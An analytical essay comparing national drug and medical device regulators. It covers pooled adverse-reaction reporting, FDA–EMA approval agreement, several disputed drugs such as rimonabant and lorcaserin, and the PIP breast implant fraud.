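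These dates probably make the programme look a little better than it was, because they compare the day the centre noticed a problem with the day a national authority acted, and some authorities may have had their own suspicions in between. Venulet was also describing his own work, and he says only that the centre did not lag behind the medical press. A 1983 survey by Geoffrey Venning found that case reports had given the first warning of most major drug reactions. Medical journals also circulate internationally, so the database often confirms a suspicion that somebody has already published.

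The Finnish decision is unusual because pooled reports seem to have informed a refusal. When a country is considering a drug already sold elsewhere, its national centre often asks Uppsala for the drug's record. The record gives a later reviewer doctors' reports on ordinary patients, which the sponsor's dossier may lack. Under the test for a catch, most of the credit for tilidine belongs to the doctors who reported dependence, since the Finnish reviewers could act on a harm that others had found.

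### Harms too common to stand out

Reports of side effects work badly when a drug makes a common condition more common. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 older people take a painkiller for a year. Without the drug, 1,000 of them would have a heart attack, and the drug causes 500 more. It also gives five people a liver disease that normally affects one person in a million. A doctor who sees the liver disease will suspect the drug, but one who sees a heart attack in a 70-year-old smoker already has an explanation, which is right in two cases out of three. Doctors will therefore report the liver cases, even though the drug causes a hundred times as many heart attacks.

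Doctors took 39 years to blame aspirin for stomach bleeding, Venulet says, and another 20 to generally accept the link. Stomach bleeding has many other causes, and most people who take aspirin don't bleed. Much of that time passed before national reporting systems existed, so aspirin is not a strict test of them, but they also rely on doctors to connect a patient's symptoms with a drug. Heart attacks in patients taking the painkiller Vioxx raised the same difficulty decades later.

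A larger database would not help much, because somebody has to compare the number of heart attacks among similar people who did and did not take the drug, using a trial or health records. Thalidomide's birth defects were so unusual that mothers' memories and sales figures could provide much of that comparison.

### Reports that nobody sends

Most suspected reactions never reach any reporting centre. Health Canada, the country's drug regulator, acknowledged in 2004 that it received between 1 and 10 percent of them. At those rates, eight reports could represent 80 to 800 cases, and the agency warned against using its database to estimate the true number. Swissmedic's *Vigilance News* attributes continued under-reporting in hospitals to lack of time and complicated paperwork.

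A legal duty to report does not necessarily help. East Germany introduced one in 1981, after appeals in medical journals had failed, and it failed too, according to Retzar. Officials often had to rely on foreign experience when they withdrew or restricted a drug. In the second half of the 1970s, some diabetes drugs called biguanides were suspected of causing lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. East Germany had no reports of it until October 1977.

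Uniform under-reporting would do limited damage to the statistics. If doctors everywhere reported one case in twenty, the observed and expected numbers would shrink together, and the IC would change only because smaller counts give a less certain result. In practice, reporting is uneven. Excluding COVID-19 vaccine reports, only 1.6 percent of VigiBase's reports come from WHO's African region, which has more than a tenth of the world's people. Doctors in different countries also notice different side effects. The British physician William Asscher pointed out at the 1993 conference that Australian doctors reported skin reactions far more often than doctors elsewhere, while American and British doctors reported more heart problems. He concluded that countries should store their reports together but not pool them.

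That advice goes too far for rare reactions, which may not show up in any other way. A reasonable compromise is to calculate the expected number of reports separately for each country and then add the results, so that Australian skin reports are compared with other Australian reports. No calculation can make up for reports that doctors never filed. If doctors everywhere fail to connect heart attacks with a drug, all 180 national centres will lack those reports, which is a correlated failure.

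### More evidence for everyone, and the same evidence

VigiBase gives a national regulator much more evidence than its own doctors could supply, and much of that evidence does not depend on the sponsor's trials. Some of it still comes from sponsors, because companies must report serious reactions they learn of, and in a few countries most reports come through them. But regulators in other countries have the same reports, so a false alarm or a missing signal can mislead all of them at once.

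Panajotovikj and Mestres found that VigiBase and the FDA's database share about 11.1 million reports, more than half of the FDA's total. Of the combinations of drug and side effect that stood out in VigiBase, 65.6 percent also stood out in the FDA's data. A regulator that finds a suspicious pattern in both databases may be counting the same patients twice.

Regulators can share evidence and still reach different judgements. Doctors in one country received a letter about clindamycin in 1974, and another country issued an official warning in 1976, although both countries belonged to the programme when the signal appeared. Pooling reports makes them less independent, but it looks worthwhile for most drugs because a small country relying only on its own reports would have too few to learn anything. Regulators lose more if they let the shared database replace the national studies that could contradict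 it.

The supply of reports also depends on politics. The United States, which hosted the pilot, left WHO on 22 January 2026, according to *The United States has officially left WHO* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026). If American reports stopped reaching Uppsala, other countries could still search the FDA's public database, but they would have to remove the duplicates and combine the evidence themselves.

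## How often national drug reviews differ and what the differences catch

Companies now often submit a new drug to several regulators within a year or two, so researchers can compare national reviews of hundreds of products. The regulators agree on almost every drug they all review. Most of their disagreements are about whether a drug works well enough, and only a few have kept a dangerous drug off one country's market after another regulator approved it.

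### Two agencies, 107 applications

In 2019, officials of the FDA and the EMA published a joint study of 107 applications for new medicines from 2014 to 2016. The two agencies' decisions matched for 91 percent of the applications at first, and for 98 percent after companies resubmitted or asked for a re-examination.

*EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* (Brennan, 2019) describes the cases where the two agencies differed. The FDA at first declined eight drugs that the EMA approved, and later approved all eight. The EMA at first declined ixazomib, a drug for a bone marrow cancer called multiple myeloma, and later approved it. The final decisions differed for only two drugs, corifollitropin alfa, a fertility drug, and ataluren, for a muscle-wasting disease. The EMA approved both and the FDA approved neither.

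Most of the eight early refusals probably reflect differences in procedure rather than warnings that Europe missed or mistakes by the FDA. When the FDA approved a drug on the second attempt, the company had usually just sent it the extra data that the EMA had seen during its first review. The EMA stops its clock while a company answers questions, whereas the FDA typically ends the review round with a complete response letter. The same question from both agencies can therefore appear in the statistics as one long European review and as an American refusal followed by an approval. The officials also found that the two agencies had raised very similar issues about the same applications, so the 91 percent figure understates how far the reviewers agreed.

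The 98 percent figure is weak evidence that the two reviews were independent. The EMA says both agencies evaluate applications separately, but it also credits their growing cooperation since 2003 for the high rate of agreement. The agencies run joint working groups and sometimes advise a company together on the design of its trials, so some of the agreement arises before a dossier exists. If both agencies accept a trial that is too short to reveal a harm, the dossier they later review will lack evidence of that harm.

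When the agencies differed, the most common reason was that they drew different conclusions about efficacy. The next most common was that they had different clinical data. Companies tended to apply to the FDA first, so the EMA often received additional trials or longer follow-up of the same patients. In those cases the EMA was more likely to grant a standard approval where the FDA had granted a provisional one. The EMA had better evidence because it reviewed the drugs later, so this difference doesn't show that its reviewers were more skilled.

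Regulators can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The FDA approved glutamine for sickle cell disease because patients who took it had fewer hospital visits for painful crises, on average, than patients on placebo. In 2019 the EMA's committee concluded that the main study had not shown that glutamine reduced these visits.

### Why other counts show far less agreement

Between 2013 and 2023 the FDA approved 583 new drugs and the EMA approved 424, but both agencies approved only 347 of the same drugs, according to Lau and Seifert. The FDA alone approved 185. The conference abstract *EMA vs FDA Approvals of Innovative Medicines* covers 2021 to 2026 and counts each approved use of a drug separately. Both agencies had approved only 29 percent of the 1,035 uses.

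The 98 percent and 29 percent figures can both be right because they have different denominators. The joint study covered applications that both agencies had handled. The abstract also includes uses that a company never proposed to the second agency, and recent ones that the second agency may not have decided on yet.

In *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*, Ding, Hopkins and Martin (2026) measured how much the first of these matters for drugs for rare diseases, known as orphan drugs. The FDA granted 814 orphan approvals from 2011 to 2023, and 271 of them had no matching authorisation in Europe at the end of that period. The EMA had refused only 9 of the 271. Companies had withdrawn 11 applications, 19 authorisations had ended or been suspended, and another 30 had been approved in Europe by September 2025. Ding and colleagues conclude that companies mostly never applied for the remaining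 202.

Similarly, Canada approved 231 of 326 orphan drugs that the FDA approved from 1999 to 2022. *Orphan Drug Approval in Canada, 1999-2022* attributes the absence of only three of the other 95 to the company withdrawing its application. A drug's absence from a country, like thalidomide's from East Germany, is poor evidence that anyone there rejected it.

Counting only formal refusals understates how often applications fail, because companies often withdraw an application when they expect a refusal. Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers (2026), in *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, found 47 full applications that failed at the EMA between 2021 and 2025. Only 16 of these, about a third, were formal refusals. Hitsch and Seifert (2026), in *Critical analysis of withdrawn drug applications in marketing authorization procedures*, examined all 330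 applications that companies withdrew from 2006 to 2024, including requests to extend existing approvals. In 87 percent of them, the EMA's committee had not been convinced that the benefits outweighed the risks.

The same two studies show that safety is seldom the reviewers' main objection. Among the 31 withdrawn applications in the newer group, reviewers had major objections to the study design in 23, to the evidence of efficacy in 20, and to safety in 12. Many applications had several of these problems.

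*Assessment of FDA-Approved Drugs Not Recommended for Use or Reimbursement* (Pham and colleagues, 2023) examined 206 drugs that the FDA approved from 2017 to 2020. Regulators abroad had refused five of them by May 2022. All five refusals came from the EMA, according to *One-fifth of recent FDA approved drugs not authorized, reimbursed in other countries* (Craven, 2023). The EMA found the study results inadequate for four of the drugs and saw only a small improvement in symptoms for the fifth. It also had safety concerns about three of the five, involving the heart, bleeding and the liver. One of those three, the osteoporosis drug abaloparatide, won European approval later in 2022.

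In Australia, Canada and Britain, agencies decide which drugs public insurance should pay for. They turned down another 42 of the 206 because the benefit was uncertain or the price too high. They can't keep a drug off the market, but in a country with public insurance, their refusal may have much the same effect for patients.

### Fifteen drugs that Canada did not approve

In *New drug submissions in Canada*, Joel Lexchin, a health policy researcher in Toronto, started with applications that had failed at Health Canada. The agency considered 272 new substances from December 2015 to the end of 2022 and approved 257. Of the other 15, it formally rejected two, and companies withdrew 13. Health Canada approved one of these, the kidney drug finerenone, after a second application.

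Lexchin found FDA approvals for seven of the 15 drugs and European approvals for six. He then compared the evidence each regulator had seen. Canada and the FDA had similar information on four of the seven drugs but reached different outcomes on all four. Canada and the EMA had similar information on five drugs and differed on two.

He concludes that regulatory culture may explain part of the difference. He reached this conclusion by elimination and did not examine how reviewers in each country had interpreted the data. His study also includes no drugs that Canada accepted and others refused, so it cannot show whether Canada is stricter overall. Health Canada approved 94 percent of substances, so it was not a harsh reviewer.

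The larger obstacle is that Health Canada explained very little. For most of the 15 drugs, it reported only that it had found "deficiencies" that would have prevented approval, so outsiders can't tell whether it had caught a real problem. One exception is volanesorsen, a drug for a rare inherited disorder of blood fats. Canada rejected it because it caused unpredictable, severe drops in platelets, which blood needs to clot. The EMA approved it six months later, based on different information. The two regulators probably disagreed about how much danger was acceptable, since Canada's concern was about the drug's known effects.

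By February 2023, when Lexchin gathered his data, two of the seven drugs that the FDA had approved had left the American market. He attributes both removals to safety and notes that the companies had withdrawn their Canadian applications 32 and 71 months before the removals. His explanation is weak in both cases, though Canada would have a remarkable record if it were right.

### Four disputed drugs

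The two drugs were lorcaserin and panobinostat. Regulators also disagreed about rimonabant and aducanumab. The four cases can be used to check whether, when only one regulator refused a drug, it did so before the harm was widely known and for reasons related to a harm that later proved real.

| Drug and use | First approval | Held back elsewhere | Left the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rimonabant, obesity | EU, June 2006 | United States, June 2007 | Suspended in the EU from late 2008 |
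| Lorcaserin, obesity | United States, June 2012 | Canada, February 2018 | United States, 2020 |
| Panobinostat, multiple myeloma | United States, February 2015 | Canada, June 2016 | United States, March 2022 |
| Aducanumab, Alzheimer's disease | United States, June 2021 | EU and Canada, spring 2022 | United States, 2024 |

Sanofi-Aventis sold rimonabant in Europe as Acomplia. The drug blocks a brain receptor that helps control appetite and the sense of reward. European reviewers knew from the trials that it made depression and anxiety more common, and they approved it with warnings.

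The FDA's reviewers saw a signal of suicidal thoughts in the same company's application and asked for more information. According to Xagena's *Rimonabant*, which reprints part of the FDA's briefing, they had the cases reclassified by specialists at Columbia University who didn't know which patients had taken the drug. Amy Egan of the FDA told the agency's outside advisers that the drug appeared to double the risk of psychiatric side effects, MDedge reported. She thought the true risk might be higher because 32 to 49 percent of patients had dropped out in the first year. Healio's *FDA panel gives thumbs down to rimonabant* reports an estimate of one additional case of suicidal thoughts or behaviour per year for every 300 patients treated. The advisers voted 14 to 0 against approval on 13 June 2007, according to Public Citizen's *Weight Loss Drug Rimonabant Can Cause Serious Physical and Psychological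 Harm* (2007), and the company withdrew its application.

A month later the EMA told doctors not to prescribe the drug to patients with major depression or to those taking antidepressants. But according to EMA's *Assessment Report for Acomplia* (2009), 6 to 20 percent of patients were still taking antidepressants alongside it. Reports of depressive disorders rose from 13 to 24 per 10,000 patients. In one trial, 43.4 percent of patients on the drug had psychiatric side effects, against 28.4 percent on placebo. Six people had killed themselves in ongoing trials, five of them on rimonabant. If the groups were of equal size, chance alone would produce a split at least that bad for the drug about one time in nine, so the suicides were worrying but far from conclusive. In October 2008 the EMA recommended suspension.

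Rimonabant is the clearest catch of the four, because the FDA's advisers objected to the same harm that ended European sales 16 months later. Europe already knew about that harm when it approved the drug. In its report, the EMA estimated the increase in risk at 1.5 to 2 times and conceded that it might not have changed since approval. Its committee had expected warnings to keep vulnerable patients away from the drug, but in practice nobody could reliably identify those patients. Patients also stopped taking the drug too soon to benefit much. The American advisers therefore did better mainly because of their judgement, though an extra year and an extra analysis also helped.

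**Lorcaserin.** The FDA asked the manufacturer, Eisai, to withdraw lorcaserin in February 2020. A trial of about 12,000 people, which the agency had required to check the drug's effect on the heart, had found cancer in 7.7 percent of patients on lorcaserin and 7.1 percent on placebo. With about 6,000 people in each group, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, roughly one time in five. The FDA judged that even a possible cancer risk outweighed the benefit of a weight-loss pill, which is reasonable, but the harm is less firmly established than with rimonabant.

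Canada's refusal came before that finding, but Health Canada reported only that the company could not answer its "open questions" about the data. Those questions may have concerned cancer, the heart or something else, so the refusal doesn't show that Canada caught the problem.

Other reviewers have a better claim to have caught the risk. The FDA turned lorcaserin down in 2010, partly because of tumours in rats, then approved it in 2012 after the company supplied further analysis. As with MER/29, the American reviewers asked a good question and then accepted an answer to it. In 2013 the company withdrew its European application when the EMA's committee was worried about tumours, among other risks. The European objection came first and concerned the right kind of harm, so if lorcaserin does cause cancer, the European reviewers caught it.

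Lexchin's explanation is probably wrong for panobinostat. The FDA had granted the drug accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence if it then runs trials to confirm the benefit. From the start, the label had a prominent FDA warning that the drug could cause severe diarrhoea and dangerous heart problems. In late 2021 Secura Bio, which then owned the drug, announced that it would give up the approval because it could not feasibly complete the required trials.

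Health Canada stopped its review in 2016 over a "major deficiency" in the company's information, but did not publish what was missing. The EMA had approved the drug in August 2015 on similar information. The drug was later withdrawn without the confirmation of benefit that the FDA had required. The withdrawal did not reveal a new danger, so the Canadian decision did not catch one.

A drug's removal from one market is generally weak evidence that it is dangerous. *US postmarketed drug removals* identifies 25 drugs that are no longer sold in the US but are still sold in at least one EU country. The FDA withdrew 15 of them.

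**Aducanumab**, an antibody from the American company Biogen, clears a protein called amyloid from the brain. Its two main trials gave conflicting results on whether it slowed patients' decline, and the FDA's outside advisers had opposed approval. The FDA approved it anyway, reasoning that clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to help. The EMA's committee considered this link unproven and was also concerned about swelling and bleeding in some patients' brains. Health Canada likewise concluded that the data did not support a clinical benefit. Biogen withdrew its European and Canadian applications.

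The trials had already shown that the drug caused brain swelling, and the FDA knew this, so the refusals did not catch a harm the agency had missed. The refusals may still have been right, because a drug with serious side effects needs a benefit to justify them. Later evidence is unlikely to settle whether they were right, since Biogen stopped selling the drug in 2024 and ended the trial meant to confirm the benefit.

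Regulators can still disagree about a drug's benefit after more evidence arrives. The FDA gave the cancer drug bevacizumab provisional approval for breast cancer in 2008 and revoked it in 2011 after seeing further studies. Europe had fully approved the same use in 2007, and *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* reported in 2020 that it had kept the approval.

### How often a safety refusal was right

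Four well-known disputes are a biased sample, since people remember the dramatic ones. Larochelle, Downing and colleagues (2017) took a more systematic sample in *Assessing the potential clinical impact of reciprocal drug approval legislation*. They identified 110 drugs that Europe or Canada approved between 2001 and 2010, before the United States did, including some that the FDA never approved. They then examined the 37 that worked in a way no drug on the American market did.

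The FDA turned down 19 of the 37 on their first submission, 12 of them at least partly for safety reasons. Nine of those 12 later won American approval. Two others, rimonabant and a cholesterol treatment that combined laropiprant with nicotinic acid, left the European market over safety. The twelfth, the heart rhythm drug vernakalant, still had no American approval in May 2016.

So about one safety refusal in six kept out a drug that Europe later abandoned as unsafe. In the hypothetical example of two independent reviewers, dangerous drugs made up about a quarter of lone refusals, but a sample of 12 is too small to distinguish one sixth from one quarter.

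The nine drugs approved later may still have been rightly refused at first. Larochelle and colleagues counted a refusal as a safety refusal if the FDA wanted a plan for monitoring patients, a new analysis of existing safety data or another study. A drug resubmitted with a monitoring plan may harm fewer people than it would have without one, and withdrawal statistics would not show the difference.

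The delays between the first foreign approval and the American one that Larochelle and colleagues list for the nine drugs range from 40 days for the painkiller ziconotide to 2,755 days for sugammadex, which reverses the effect of muscle relaxants after surgery. The median is 312 days. The delays add up to about 15.6 years, almost half of it for sugammadex. Some of that time passed before the companies had applied for American approval, so the refusals caused only part of it.

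Nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether the refusals did more good than harm. If each of the nine drugs would have saved 100 American lives a year beyond what existing treatments could do, the delays led to about 1,560 deaths. The refusals would then have prevented as many deaths only if the two unsafe drugs would each have killed about 780 Americans before being withdrawn. The assumption of 100 lives is probably too high for most of the nine, since American doctors already had another treatment for the same condition for all of them except sugammadex. But if even one of the delayed drugs was a major advance, the deaths from its delay could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

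### The drug lag

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, made the harm of delay a public issue in the early 1970s with the phrase "drug lag". He compared the new drugs that reached the United States and Britain from 1962 to 1971. In the fields he studied, nearly four times as many drugs had become available only in Britain as only in the United States. Like Peltzman, he largely blamed the stricter American law of 1962.

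One of the drugs Wardell wanted Americans to have was practolol, a beta blocker, which slows the heart. He estimated that it could save about 10,000 American lives a year. By the mid-1970s, British doctors had found that long-term use could damage the eyes and scar the lining of the abdomen, and the manufacturer withdrew it from general use. The American delay had protected patients by luck, since reviewers had not foreseen these harms. Practolol did not refute Wardell's broader point, though. Trials later showed that other beta blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack, so the delay harmed Americans who went without any of them.

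Recent critics want the United States to accept foreign approvals. City Journal finds it paradoxical that American law lets seriously ill patients try drugs that have passed only the first phase of testing, but not drugs that a foreign regulator has fully evaluated and the FDA has not. The proposed RESULT Act would have given the FDA 30 days to review a product already approved in Europe, Israel, Australia, Canada or Japan, if it filled an unmet need. Congress could have overridden a refusal.

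Larochelle and colleagues tested how much such a law would have helped. Of the 110 drugs that came to Europe or Canada first, only ten both worked in a new way and treated a condition for which Americans had no alternative. Nine of the ten were for rare diseases. The FDA had initially refused only four of the ten. It approved three at the first attempt, and for the other three, the company had withdrawn its application or never filed one.

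This is a good reply to the claim that American reviewers were holding back many vital drugs, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. "Alternative" is a loose standard, because a second drug can help patients when the first doesn't work for them. Easier approval might also have persuaded more companies to file in the United States. Few patients needed those nine rare-disease drugs, but the delay mattered a great deal to them.

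Other regulators now mostly approve drugs later than the FDA does. For the 162 drugs that Pham and colleagues could match, the median delay was 12 months. Europe may be falling further behind. About 65 percent of the drugs that the FDA approved from 2014 to 2018 had European authorisation within two years, compared with 46 percent of those it approved from 2019 to 2023, according to the conference abstract *Is Europe Becoming a Later Regulatory Launch Market* (2026). The abstract mentions European pricing as a possible cause but cannot establish it.

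Much of Europe's delay comes from companies that apply late or never, and faster review would do little about that. Breast cancer drugs are an exception. They reached Europe about a year late, and the European procedure itself took a median of about 270 days longer than the American one. About two months of the European procedure passed after the EMA's committee had recommended approval, while the drug waited for the European Commission's formal decision. *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* cites an estimate that introducing a single new cancer drug one year earlier could gain patients thousands of years of life. Shortening the two-month wait would give European patients some of that benefit without removing any of the scientific review.

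## Medical devices under two different legal tests

American and European regulators usually agree about drugs, but their decisions on medical devices are harder to compare because, for many years, Europe's legal test for high-risk devices was much looser than the American one. Disagreements about devices therefore often came from differences in the law rather than in reviewers' judgment.

### Two ways onto the market

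In the United States, the FDA itself reviews high-risk devices, such as artificial heart valves. The maker has to show that the device is safe and effective, usually with trials in patients. Most moderate-risk devices take an easier route, called 510(k) after a section of the law. Their makers only have to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale, as *From Registry to Reality* explains, and seldom have to run a trial.

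In Europe, the maker hires a notified body, which is an organisation, usually a private firm, appointed by a national government to certify devices. The maker can choose any notified body in the EU. For a high-risk device, the notified body reads the design file and audits the maker's quality system. If satisfied, it issues certificates that let the maker put the CE mark on the product and sell it in every EU country. It then usually audits the factory once a year. Under the older rules, it did not have to send its audit reports to any government, according to Afssaps' *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012), a review by France's drug and device regulator of its own record. National regulators mostly stepped in only after a device was on sale, so there was normally no second review within Europe.

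Those rules required a device to be acceptably safe and to perform as its maker intended, but not to make patients better off. The STARFlex implant, for example, was meant to close a small hole between the heart's upper chambers that some doctors blame for strokes, and it did so in most patients. But in CLOSURE I, a trial of 909 people, 5.5 percent of those with the implant and 6.8 percent of those who took only drugs had a stroke or another of the trial's outcome events within two years, a difference that chance could easily explain.

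### The FDA's list of twelve

In May 2012 the FDA issued a report on 12 devices that Europe had allowed and the United States had not. All had proved dangerous or ineffective, according to FDAnews' *EU-Style Device Approval Poses Patient Safety Risks, FDA Says* (2012). They included breast implants and stents for repairing aneurysms, TechNewsLit reports. The FDA complained that notified bodies often accepted laboratory tests, literature reviews or small trials, which can miss dangers.

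The coronary stent CoStar illustrates that complaint. Stents are small tubes that hold arteries open, and CoStar also released a drug to stop the artery from narrowing again. It received the CE mark in 2006. For American approval, its maker ran COSTAR II, a trial that compared it with an established stent in about 1,700 patients. Within eight months, 11.0 percent of the CoStar patients had died, had a heart attack or needed another procedure on the same artery, compared with 6.9 percent of those with the established stent. Most of the difference came from repeat procedures. The maker gave up its American application in 2007 and stopped selling the stent elsewhere. European patients had been receiving it for more than a year before anyone had the results of a large comparison.

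The FDA had a stake in the argument because device companies were complaining that it was slow. William Maisel, a senior official in its device division, said the agency was "anticipating questions about the type of data we ask for", according to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff. Newspapers obtained the report before its release, and *The lack of implant regulation in Europe is finally starting to bite* (Cohen, 2012) used it to argue for stricter European rules. The FDA decided not to circulate the report widely, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA Will Not Broadly Release Report Criticizing EU Oversight*.

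One side's list of failures cannot show how often the stricter test helps. It leaves out good devices that Americans received late, such as heart valves that doctors insert through a blood vessel, which reached Europe about four years earlier. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, looked at 27 heart and vessel devices with the CE mark, which they had not selected for failure. Only seven also had FDA approval, with a lag of three to seven years. As with drugs, some of the other 20 may lack approval because nobody applied for it. Wild and her colleagues could not see what evidence the notified bodies had used, so they relied on Austrian assessments from about the same time.

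### Alerts and recalls

In a broader comparison published in *The BMJ* in 2016, Thomas Hwang and colleagues studied 309 heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in Europe. The United States had also approved 67 percent of them, and Europe had approved 63 percent of those first, according to *Devices approved 1st in the EU linked to more safety issues* in Becker's Spine Review. Safety alerts or recalls followed for 27 percent of the devices that Europe approved first (62 of 232) and 14 percent of those that the United States approved first (11 of 77). After Hwang and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the devices, the rate was 2.9 times as high in the Europe-first group (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

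This is the best evidence that the American test screened out risky devices, but it has another possible explanation. Companies could choose where to launch, and they had good reason to try their least proven ideas in Europe. The Europe-first group also includes the 103 devices that the United States had not approved at all. Either way, Europeans were exposed to more devices that later caused trouble. Hwang told TCTMD, in *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, that Europe is good at quickly approving devices with a large benefit, but that a fast system with no way to separate these from the rest will also let in dangerous or useless ones.

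Industry studies favoured Europe. BCG's *EU medical device approval safety assessment* (2011), funded by the American device makers' association AdvaMed, compared serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 and concluded that the European and American systems were about equally safe. In a 2010 survey by Josh Makower of Stanford University, more than 200 companies found the European process faster, cheaper and more predictable, according to *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*. The survey is useful evidence about the approval process, but not about patient outcomes.

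Recall counts are a poor measure of harm when nobody collects them properly, and Europe had no central public list of recalls. Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012), in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, cite a count of British safety notices from manufacturers, which rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010. Devices cannot have become twelve times as dangerous in four years, so most of the rise must reflect increased reporting. The researchers who made that count also asked the makers of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices for details, including the clinical evidence behind the European approval, but only four makers supplied them.

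Gaffney (2012) reports in *Study* that Kramer and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of the two systems and found that neither was clearly better. This is weak evidence that the systems were equally safe, because so much of the European evidence was secret or missing.

### The breast implants from La Seyne-sur-Mer

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants in 71 countries. Its design file named a medical gel from Nusil. In March 2010 French inspectors found that PIP was using its own gel, which was at least 90 percent industrial silicone oil. Afssaps later concluded that nearly all the gels PIP had used failed to meet the specification. Tests showed that PIP's gel irritated tissue and varied from batch to batch. The government advised 30,000 Frenchwomen to have their implants removed, according to AFP's *US warned French implant maker as far back as 2000* (2011).

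PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company that announced its audits in advance. It audited PIP 12 times between 1997 and January 2010, and PIP passed every time. Other inspectors also visited the factory.

| Date | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | TÜV Rheinland audit | Quality system compliant |
| May 2000 | FDA inspection, saline implants | At least 11 breaches of good manufacturing practice |
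| November 2000 | TÜV Rheinland audit | Quality system compliant |
| April 2001 | Afssaps review of the silicone file | Suspension of sales lifted |
| June 2001 | Afssaps inspection | Only the Nusil gel seen; one batch wrongly mixed |
| January 2010 | TÜV Rheinland audit | Quality system compliant |
| March 2010 | Afssaps inspection | Unauthorised gel |

The FDA visited PIP's factory in France because it was moving saline implants from the 510(k) route to full approval. In June 2000 it told PIP that the company's breaches might be "symptomatic of serious underlying problems", AFP reports. TradeArabia's *FDA warned PIP on breast implants in 2000* (2011) gives the number of breaches. TÜV Rheinland passed the same factory four months before the FDA's visit and again six months after it.

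The FDA's inspection gave warning about the company but did not detect the later fraud. It concerned saline implants, and Afssaps traces the substitute gel back only to 2001. PIP's silicone implants stayed off the ordinary American market mainly because the FDA had restricted all silicone implants in 1992. The FDA published its letter, but the French authorities did not know about it. If they had, they might have looked harder at PIP's silicone file, which reached them four months later.

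In December 2000 Afssaps suspended PIP's silicone implants because it lacked data on leakage and on how the body tolerates the gel. Europe rarely had this kind of second review. PIP sent more tests, some of them on Nusil's material, and Afssaps lifted the suspension. Even a careful review of those tests on paper could not show what PIP would put in its implants. The agency's laboratory then examined implants that PIP had sent in, and these met the specification.

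Not every factory visit helped. In 2001, French inspectors found a batch in which the gel's two components were in a ratio of 2.7 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. PIP blamed a weighing error, and Afssaps closed the matter. Australia's regulator, the TGA, audited the factory in November 2003 (*Conformity Assessment Audit Deficiency Report*), but the fraud continued for more than six years afterwards. Afssaps doubts that even an unannounced inspection would have exposed it.

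The March 2010 inspection succeeded because the inspectors knew what to look for, even though they had given PIP five days' notice. A surgeon in Marseille had been reporting early ruptures since July 2008, and in November 2009 an expert had forwarded photographs of containers of another raw material. The inspector received a similar photograph the day before the visit.

Rupture reports alone would not have singled out PIP. By the end of 2009, doctors had reported ruptures in about 0.11 percent of its silicone implants sold in France, slightly below the figure for Sebbin, a rival brand. Including PIP's own reports raised its figure to 0.61 percent, but Afssaps attributed this to PIP reporting more than its competitors. The Marseille surgeon wrote to the agency in November 2008 and October 2009, and it replied in March 2010.

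The simplest test was to compare the gel PIP bought with the implants it sold. PIP sold 8,164 silicone implants in France in 2007. At a typical 300 grams each, these alone would have needed about 2.4 tonnes of gel, a figure an auditor could have checked against the invoices from Nusil. An appeal court cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that ruling in 2018 because the judges had not asked whether the accounts would have revealed the mismatch, according to a government reply to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold the company liable. It found that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed the "obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP bought and the implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation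 to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that 13 women won an average of 16,555 euros each in a later case.

PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland too, but TÜV Rheinland was less likely to ask hard questions because PIP had chosen it and could have chosen another notified body. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports that one notified body described itself as working on the manufacturer's behalf when it declined to share clinical data.

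### Europe's new rules and their revision

The EU adopted a stricter device regulation in 2017 and applied it from May 2021. Makers of high-risk devices need more clinical evidence, and panels of outside experts review some of the notified bodies' assessments. Governments had to vet the notified bodies again before those bodies could certify devices under the new rules. Notified bodies must also visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years, which France had asked for after PIP. Devices with older certificates received extra time to comply, in many cases until the end of 2027 or 2028.

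It is hard to tell whether patients are safer under the EU Medical Device Regulation. Haimerl, D'Agosto and colleagues point out in *Deficiencies of the EU Medical Device Regulation when applying its own rules* (2026) that people have argued about the regulation's success since 2017 without a thorough analysis. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that notified bodies were still asking in 2026 for access to Eudamed, the EU's device database.

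The European Commission wants to loosen the rules. In December 2025 it proposed ending the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates and putting some devices in lower risk classes, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. TÜV-Verband, which represents the TÜV companies, objects in *Medizinprodukte* that the proposal would largely abolish unannounced audits. Those companies earn money from audits, but the PIP case makes the objection worth hearing. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The full Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text.

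### Metal hips that both systems let through

DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, made an artificial hip called the ASR, in which a metal ball moves against a metal cup. The surfaces shed metal particles, which damaged the surrounding tissue in many patients so badly that surgeons had to replace the joint.

DePuy sold two versions of its ASR hip implant: the ASR XL, which replaced the whole joint, and a resurfacing version, which capped the top of the thigh bone. Both received the CE mark. In 2005 the FDA cleared the XL through the 510(k) route as equivalent to older hips, without a clinical trial. The resurfacing version had to go through full approval, and in August 2009 the FDA declined to approve it on the data DePuy had supplied. The difference in legal tests explains these outcomes better than the skill of the FDA's reviewers does.

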